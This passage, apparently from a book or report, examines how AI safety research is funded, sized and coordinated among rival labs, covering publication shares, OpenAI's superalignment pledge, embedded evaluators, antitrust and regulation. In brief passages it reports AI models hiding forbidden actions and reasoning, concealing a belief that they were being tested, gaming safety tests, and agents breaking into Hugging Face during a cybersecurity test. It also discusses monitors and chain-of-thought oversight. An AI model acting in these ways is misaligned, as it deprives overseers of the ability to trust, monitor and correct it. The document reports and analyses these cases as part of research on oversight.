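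Navaie argues that AI safety research needs stricter rules than the rest of machine learning, because a safety claim is about what a system will never do. A model that behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests has a good average but may still be unsafe because of the other 0.1 per cent. He proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification. He recognizes that researchers might not adopt it, because the first to do so would take on extra work and publish more slowly while others carried on as before. A funder or conference would therefore probably have to require it.

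The growth since 2023 has changed how far the criticism applies. If most new safety papers come from people outside the community, those papers go through the same peer review as other machine learning papers and follow the field's usual practices, including its reliance on benchmarks.

### How much safety research there is

Estimates of safety's share of AI research differ widely, mainly because people draw the boundary in different places.

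| Study | What counts as safety | Where it looked | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Anything commonly linked to AI safety, security and related concerns | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | About 2%, 2018–2023 |
| *Brainrot* | A wide range of threats, from hazardous information to addiction | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and language conferences | 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |
| Silva and Oduro | Misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems | Ten conferences | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
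| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Frontier systems and misalignment | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 1.0% in 2022, 6.1% in 2025 |

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, found about 45,000 safety articles in six years. Its definition of safety is the broadest in the table, but the share of safety articles is low because the study covers all AI research, including thousands of papers that apply AI to farming or medicine. The other three studies cover leading conferences.

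*Brainrot* (2026) gives a share nine times as high as the LessWrong analysis does for 2022, but only twice as high for 2025. Work on safety in a loose sense was therefore already common before ChatGPT and has grown moderately, while safety work on the most capable models has grown steeply. Some of that steep growth may be relabelling, since a researcher who once tested image classifiers can now test chatbots and call the work frontier safety.

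The two narrow estimates agree closely, but they aren't independent, because both relied on DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts and used similar lists of subjects. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, repeated part of their classification with a model from another company. The two models agreed well on which papers might concern safety or ethics, but less well on how central those topics were to each paper.

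Both studies also found that researchers concentrate on a few topics. In the LessWrong data, interpretability, which aims to explain what happens inside a model, is the largest with 657 papers, followed by training methods for alignment with 457. Only nine papers concern control, or ways to stop a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, and three concern biological risks. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent of the safety total, on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risks combined. Very few conference papers address the dangers that led donors to fund the field, but these counts understate the work on them, much of which appears in company reports, preprints and forum posts.

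The figures for staff and money are rougher. *Field Building Analysis*, a compilation of other people's estimates, puts the specialist workforce at about 1,100 full-time people in 2025, about 600 of them technical. Those 600 evidently didn't write all of the 1,282 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted that year, because at five authors per paper, each person would have had to co-author more than ten. The compilation puts philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024, about 2 per cent of what OpenAI spent that year on computing for research and development. That figure excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams, for which nobody has published a reliable total.

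### What researchers say and what they do

The research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading conferences how much society should prioritize AI safety research, compared with now. In 2016, about half wanted it prioritized more. That share was 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023, when 2,778 people took part. In a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers, it was 68 per cent.

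Stated support for safety research rose years before the amount of research did. In 2022, more than two-thirds of survey respondents wanted more safety research, but only 1 per cent of papers at the three conferences were about safety in the narrow sense. That share has since risen eightfold, while opinion had hardly changed by the last survey.

Part of the early gap comes from the survey question, because AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include policy work and formal proofs that software behaves correctly. It also asked about society's priorities, and someone can want more safety research but hope that other people will do it. People who care about the subject may also have been more likely to reply. But these explanations apply to every year, so they can't account for the rise in papers after 2023.

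AI safety research probably grew mainly because the problem became easier to study and more useful to solve. After ChatGPT's release, anyone could find a way to make a famous model misbehave and write a paper about it. Open-weight models let university groups look inside systems that resembled the commercial ones. Companies with products to protect wanted to hire people who could do both kinds of work. These changes brought the rewards sooner, which is what gets people to switch in the example of 100 researchers and two methods. Grants from 2022 probably helped too, since they would have produced papers a year or two later, but the fastest growth came after the FTX fund, a major donor, had closed.

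### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead it. They aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years, largely by building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

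The wording could be read as promising very different amounts of compute. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise, and then uses 100, 250, 625 and about 1,560 units over the next four years. A fifth of what it had at the start is 20 units, or 0.8 per cent of everything it uses in those four years. A fifth of what it uses each year adds up to about 507 units, 25 times as much. Many people outside the company understood the promise in the second way, although the wording fits the first better.

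In December 2023 the team published research in which a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4. On language tasks, the stronger model performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The experiment was a small-scale version of people supervising a system smarter than they are. OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also set up a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers.

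Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, moving its members into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for graphics chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20 per cent.

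OpenAI published no accounts of the team's compute, so outsiders can't check how much it received. The pledge had no schedule, no auditor and no consequence if the company missed it. OpenAI could have used the team's chips for products or new models, and the executives who allocated the chips were also responsible for those. Leike and Sutskever had the authority to choose their team's direction, which was all Kitcher's head of a laboratory needed, but not to allocate computers to it.

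Anthropic, which Leike joined, made a different kind of promise in February 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for breaking its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything that the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, could find together. Anthropic reported meeting the goal on 6 October. Outsiders can hold a company to a result and a date more easily than to a share of compute, though in this case Anthropic also judged whether it had succeeded. A company that sets its own goals also has a reason to choose ones it expects to meet over the hardest safety problems, which are difficult to schedule.

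### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

Interpretability was for years the clearest example of a frontier lab funding slow, basic safety research. Anthropic's team wanted to explain a neural network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and working out how they produce its behaviour. On 3 December 2026 the team announced different priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science of how models think and generalize.

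Lindsey's reasons are mostly about need. Safety staff used to learn a good deal from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its predecessors. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The other reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better.

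*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, into words. The team trained one copy of the model to describe the numbers and another to rebuild them from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have captured much of the information. Using this method, the team found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Nothing in the training forces the descriptions to be true, so the team checked its findings by other means. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

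Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues announced in December 2025 that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could quickly test their progress with experiments.

Two of the best-known teams in the field have therefore stopped treating the same long-term goal as their main aim. This is defensible, because if very powerful AI is only a few years away, an explanation that arrives in ten years is useless, however good it is. But the two teams read the same papers and face the same pressures, so they could both be making the same mistake.

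Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, has since argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the ambitious goal is more achievable than either team thought. Many neurons, the units inside a network, seem to respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated ideas together, so researchers trained a second model to untangle them. Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. In his view, the neuron was detecting a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts, and much of the remaining confusion came from design faults in the old network and from weak tools. He reports that in networks with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

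He calls this a working hypothesis, but Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, thinks people understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata is a maverick in Weisberg and Muldoon's terms, and the older approach now depends more on people like him finding a sponsor.

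### The Singapore Consensus and the Alignment Project

In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from companies, universities and public institutes to agree on what safety researchers should study. The organizers included Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, as well as Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The resulting Singapore Consensus sorted the work into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The Singapore Consensus didn't specify how much money each area needed or who would do the work. An agenda this broad is easy to agree on, partly because few safety researchers have to change subject to follow it.

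In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann (2026) and more than 100 other contributors from 13 countries published the second version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also singles out some urgent problems, including open-weight models that people can strip of their safeguards and models that behave differently when they detect a test. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part in a personal capacity, as did staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

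The 2026 contributors also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, companies lacked reasons to use what researchers already knew, and no research agenda can supply those reasons.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took a narrower approach and offered funding. It opened its Alignment Project to applicants on 30 July 2025, with a deadline in September. *The Alignment Project* sets out two main questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to, and how to design systems that don't try. The first is the problem of control, on which the LessWrong analysis found nine conference papers in eight years. The institute was paying people to move to a subject on which the field had done almost no work, as Kitcher's planner would.

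The institute first screened applicants through expressions of interest. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. More than £27 million was available, an average of about £450,000 per project, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Some recipients also got computing power, and the institute's researchers offered advice. The advisory board included Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on control.

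The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the other backers, including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and CIFAR, which supported neural networks when few others would. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and roughly 0.15 per cent of what it spent on research computing in 2024. Its vice-president for research, Mia Glaese, said that the hardest problems needed independent teams testing different assumptions. Researchers whose grants come partly from the companies they study may hesitate to embarrass them, although a publicly managed shared fund probably carries less of this risk than a direct grant.

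The same announcement promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had started moving into alignment in the hope of a second round would have had to find other funding. A doctorate usually takes three years or more, so a single round of grants can start work on a long-term problem without giving researchers any assurance of a career in it.

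### Does safety crowd out present harms?

Some researchers, including Silva and Oduro, who argue the point at length, object that this effort draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Companies' safety policies mostly specify what to do if a model could help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape control. Most don't specify what to do if a model could cause racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro examined mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of papers on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none mentions Black communities.

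The publication figures don't show safety displacing ethics, however. Between 2020 and 2025, ethics papers at the ten conferences rose from 318 to 1,213, or 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of the total. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by growing faster. The objection is stronger for the main machine learning and language conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of papers, and nobody knows how much ethics research there would have been if safety had stayed small. Some of the contrast also comes from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro normally count social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this, and found a similar result when they separately checked the words authors used for racial harm.

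In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from the present harms of AI. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, it made participants more concerned about existential risk but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about foundations and ministries, which have fixed budgets and must fund one priority at the expense of another.

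Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would end the division between AI safety and AI ethics by counting any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. Funders could then compare work on bias and work on loss of control on their merits. The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers some of this wider range, with priorities on child sexual abuse material and on chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their vocabulary and found that only 9.5 per cent used terms from both fields.

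The separation between safety and ethics research can hurt safety research by its own standards. Silva and Oduro point to several papers which found that toxic-language filters, and some training meant to make models behave better, worked badly for speakers of African American English. These were failures of safety methods, but the papers presented them as ethics problems, so someone who followed only the safety literature could easily have missed them.

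## Attempts to coordinate safety work among rival companies

A few companies that compete for the same customers do much of the work on the most dangerous failures of AI. They would all suffer if a powerful system escaped human control, and a safety method published by one would help the others. But each has a reason to wait for someone else to fund the research.

### Five labs with a common problem

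Suppose five labs can each produce one unit of safety research and share it. A unit costs its maker 1 and is worth 0.6 to each lab, including the maker. Each unit is therefore worth 3 to the five labs together, but a lab that is the only one to produce a unit loses 0.4.

| Other labs that contribute | Result for a lab that contributes | Result for a lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
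| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

If all five labs contribute, each ends up 2 better off than if none does. But in every row, a lab saves 0.4 by not contributing, so even a lab that is certain the other four will pay does better by keeping its money. All five could therefore sincerely want the research and still not do it.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the labs face the same choice every year, and all of them stop contributing for good once anyone skips a year. A lab that skips gains 0.4 once and then loses 2 in every later year, so it does better to keep contributing as long as the chance of another round is at least one in six. But the threat works only if the others notice, and they might not, because a lab that has stopped trying can still publish a few minor papers.

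The example understates a company's incentive to do safety work that also improves its product. If a unit of such work brings the company another 0.5 in sales, the company gains 0.1 even when it pays for the work alone, so it needs no agreement with anyone. Companies have this incentive to stop a coding agent from deleting a customer's files, but much less incentive to study how to control a system more capable than anything they sell.

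It also understates the effect of competition. Suppose a lab that diverts people and chips to safety loses a further 0.5 because it falls behind its rivals. Contributing alone now leaves it 0.9 worse off. If all five divert the same amount, nobody falls behind and each still ends up 2 better off. Competition therefore more than doubles the gain from breaking an agreement, without changing the agreement's value.

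### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse this second, competitive situation. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They imagine two companies that can each develop AI responsibly, which counts as cooperating, or cut corners, which counts as defecting. A company that gives its rival a probability p of cooperating does better to cooperate if

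pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Here a is a company's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from cooperating together (a higher a), lose less by cooperating alone (a higher b), gain less by defecting alone (a lower c), or expect a worse result if both defect (a lower d).

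Suppose two rival companies each choose whether to cooperate on safety. In this invented example, a company's payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, 2 if only its rival cooperates, and 1 if neither does. It should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If a fine cuts the payoff for defecting against a cooperating rival from 2 to 1, the company should cooperate as long as it thinks the chance of its rival cooperating is above one in three. If being first is so valuable that this payoff rises to 4, the company should defect however much it trusts its rival. Trust and payoffs therefore can't fully substitute for each other, and appeals to good faith are likely to fail when the prize for winning is very large.

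Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leading companies are close together, because a small cut in safety work could then change who is ahead. They also note that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a one-round game than a repeated one. A company that expects the decisive advances within two or three years has less future cooperation to lose by cutting safety work now.

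They acknowledge the model's limits. Real companies can cooperate partially or spend too little on safety without meaning to, and they often can't tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Being first may also be worth less than people assume, since a later company can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes.

The American nuclear and chemical industries have both tried to police themselves. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose penalties.

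### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and asked governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

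No major lab announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was describing its plans and made no commitment. Google said in May that it was training Gemini. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were over.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Pausing would have been expensive, and the signatories had no means of changing what a lab would gain or lose by it. Nobody had agreed to inspect training runs, so a lab that paused couldn't have known whether its rivals had too. The threshold also favored companies that were behind, which could keep training until they reached GPT-4's level, while OpenAI would have had to stop training more powerful models.

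According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported by September 2026 that they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. A company whose own agents are causing trouble gets much of the benefit of fixing them, so it has less need to wait for rivals to fix theirs.

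### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and tries to agree on good practice. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. In March 2025 the Forum said all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

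The fund is a small version of what the five labs in the example need, since several companies pay and everyone can read the results. But its $10 million is about 0.2 per cent of what OpenAI alone spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The agreement to share information is perhaps more useful. When a company warns the others about a new way to misuse models, the sender loses little and the others benefit straight away, so sharing warnings requires much less trust than a promise to spend money or go slower.

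The Forum can't fine its members or inspect their training runs, so it resembles Responsible Care more than the nuclear scheme. It also had no Chinese members in those years, so it could not have organized a pause that covered all the leading developers.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally resisted attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. On one set of questions designed to catch invented facts, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

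Neither company had to give away much, because the models were already public. Each company learned how its product behaved on tests its own staff hadn't designed, so the work improved the product as well as adding to shared knowledge. This may be why two close competitors could agree to it. Companies can also share the work of finding a model's weaknesses much more easily than the details of how to train one.

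Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, examine systems they hadn't released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this pilot, in which each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A shared evaluator can compare rival companies without their having to reveal secrets to one another.

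Staff of competing labs also write papers together. In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that reading a model's written reasoning gives its developers a useful but fragile way to catch bad intentions, and urged companies to consider this when deciding how to train models. A company that follows the advice might have to give up a more efficient method, and the paper is not binding. In December 2026 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Such theory is fairly easy to share because it is useful to everyone and reveals little about any product.

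### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which tests models for attempts to deceive or undermine their developers, argued that outside tests just before a release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes giving outside testers the same access as employees.

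Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal that September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier lab to admit a team of outside evaluators who would check whether it kept its safety commitments, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Altman made a matching pledge on 12 September. If it worked, such a system would let each company find out whether its rivals were keeping their word, which the 2023 letter did not.

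Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks and equipment at the company and roughly the same tools as its risk assessment staff. Anthropic can require them to remove information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut.

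These terms give METR more freedom than it had before. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to an agreement that let Anthropic veto all of it, but Anthropic cut nothing.

Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of the company's research speed-up. The right to redact matters more as reviewers get deeper access. Earlier reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they knew much less that a rival could use. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, which is broader than the categories the company had announced three weeks earlier. METR was still free to publish its main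 conclusions about risk, including some that disagreed with Anthropic's.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

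Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for its team: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

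Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
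|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of risk staff | Information in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on four questions | Confidential information and unconfirmed statements by employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with selected models and tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

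NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. The company must approve those employees in advance or help arrange the conversation. It told NPR that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it well short of Altman's pledge.

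Amodei compared the evaluators in Anthropic's arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The first two problems could shrink as the field grows. The third is more basic, because a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings.

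Cotra, who has also written for METR, thinks talk of auditing is premature until there is an agreed way to measure whether a powerful system would resist human control. A model can pass a test because its training taught it to do well on tests. So an evaluator with excellent access might confirm that a lab had followed its rules but not know whether the rules made anyone safer.

### The antitrust question

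American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver.

They may both be right, depending on what the companies want to do. A 1984 federal law gives joint research some protection. Courts have to weigh the benefits of such research, and companies that notify the government about a venture are liable only for actual damages, not triple. Five labs that pooled their safety research would face fairly little legal risk, but if they agreed to release models more slowly, they would be withholding something from their customers, which is much closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

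A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree on a slower pace. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they could not defend the agreement by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. The companies would have to explain why their case is different.

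On 18 September 2026 several chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Under American law the plaintiffs have to show more than similar behaviour, because rivals often make the same decision independently. Askell and colleagues argue that companies build trust by being open about what they intend to do, but a plaintiff can quote such statements as evidence of a conspiracy.

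The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could get guidance sooner than an exemption, and it would leave them less room to fix prices in the name of safety. But guidance covers only how the government is likely to act, so it wouldn't necessarily stop customers from bringing a private suit like the one in September.

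### What a central authority could add

A government can change the payoffs, which the companies can't easily do for each other. In the five-lab example, any penalty above 0.4 for failing to contribute makes contributing the best choice, whatever the other labs do. A levy would work just as well. A government could also put every lab under the same inspection terms, so that the most open company isn't the only one whose problems become public.

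By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

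A regulator that can block a product's release doesn't control research, because the company still chooses how to make the product safe. The regulator does influence research indirectly, since a lab that needs approval will study whatever the regulator tests, much as DARPA's speech teams worked to lower the word error rate. But blocking a release comes too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would regulate development the most, through its evaluators and its possible limits on capabilities.

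None of these powers amounts to a research programme, because a government can block a model's release without knowing how to make a better one. Governments can also fund safety research without having that power, as Britain has done through grants.

National laws also leave out foreign rivals. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact could cover developers that the Frontier Model Forum did not. Disclosure and independent checks could also give governments more confidence that companies abroad were behaving responsibly. But agreeing on principles would not settle who pays for shared research, and countries would still have to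 enforce them.

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. More than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5 per cent expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Respondents thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules. More than 70 per cent named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change.

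### The case against central direction

If a regulator makes a bad rule, a whole industry has to follow it. Askell and colleagues warn that officials who can't judge how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and that companies can move to countries with weaker rules. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, a regulator that wrote safety tests into its rules in 2027 would have to choose among methods that researchers don't yet trust. Labs would then have a legal reason to keep using those methods after better ones appeared.

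Companies could also capture the regulator, so that it served the businesses it is supposed to control. CFR's respondents named this among their main concerns. The labs have most of the expertise and can offer officials well-paid jobs. A large company can also afford to comply with complicated rules that would ruin a small one. Giving the regulator power over research as well as release would make it more valuable to capture, because a company could then try to have its own method declared the standard.

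Central direction could also make safety research less varied. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic said that no single team could explore all the useful ways to evaluate them. Labs already tend to make similar choices without being told to, as two interpretability teams did when they gave up the same long-term goal. An official list of approved safety methods would probably make their choices even more similar, which would be dangerous if those methods all failed for the same reason.

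Polanyi's argument against planning is about who should choose the problems, but the five labs cannot agree on who should pay. A government could make them pay without choosing the research itself, by collecting a levy from every large developer and dividing the money among several independent funders with different tastes. Companies would still have a reason to influence the funders, but they would have to win over several committees instead of one, and one funder's mistake would affect only part of the field.
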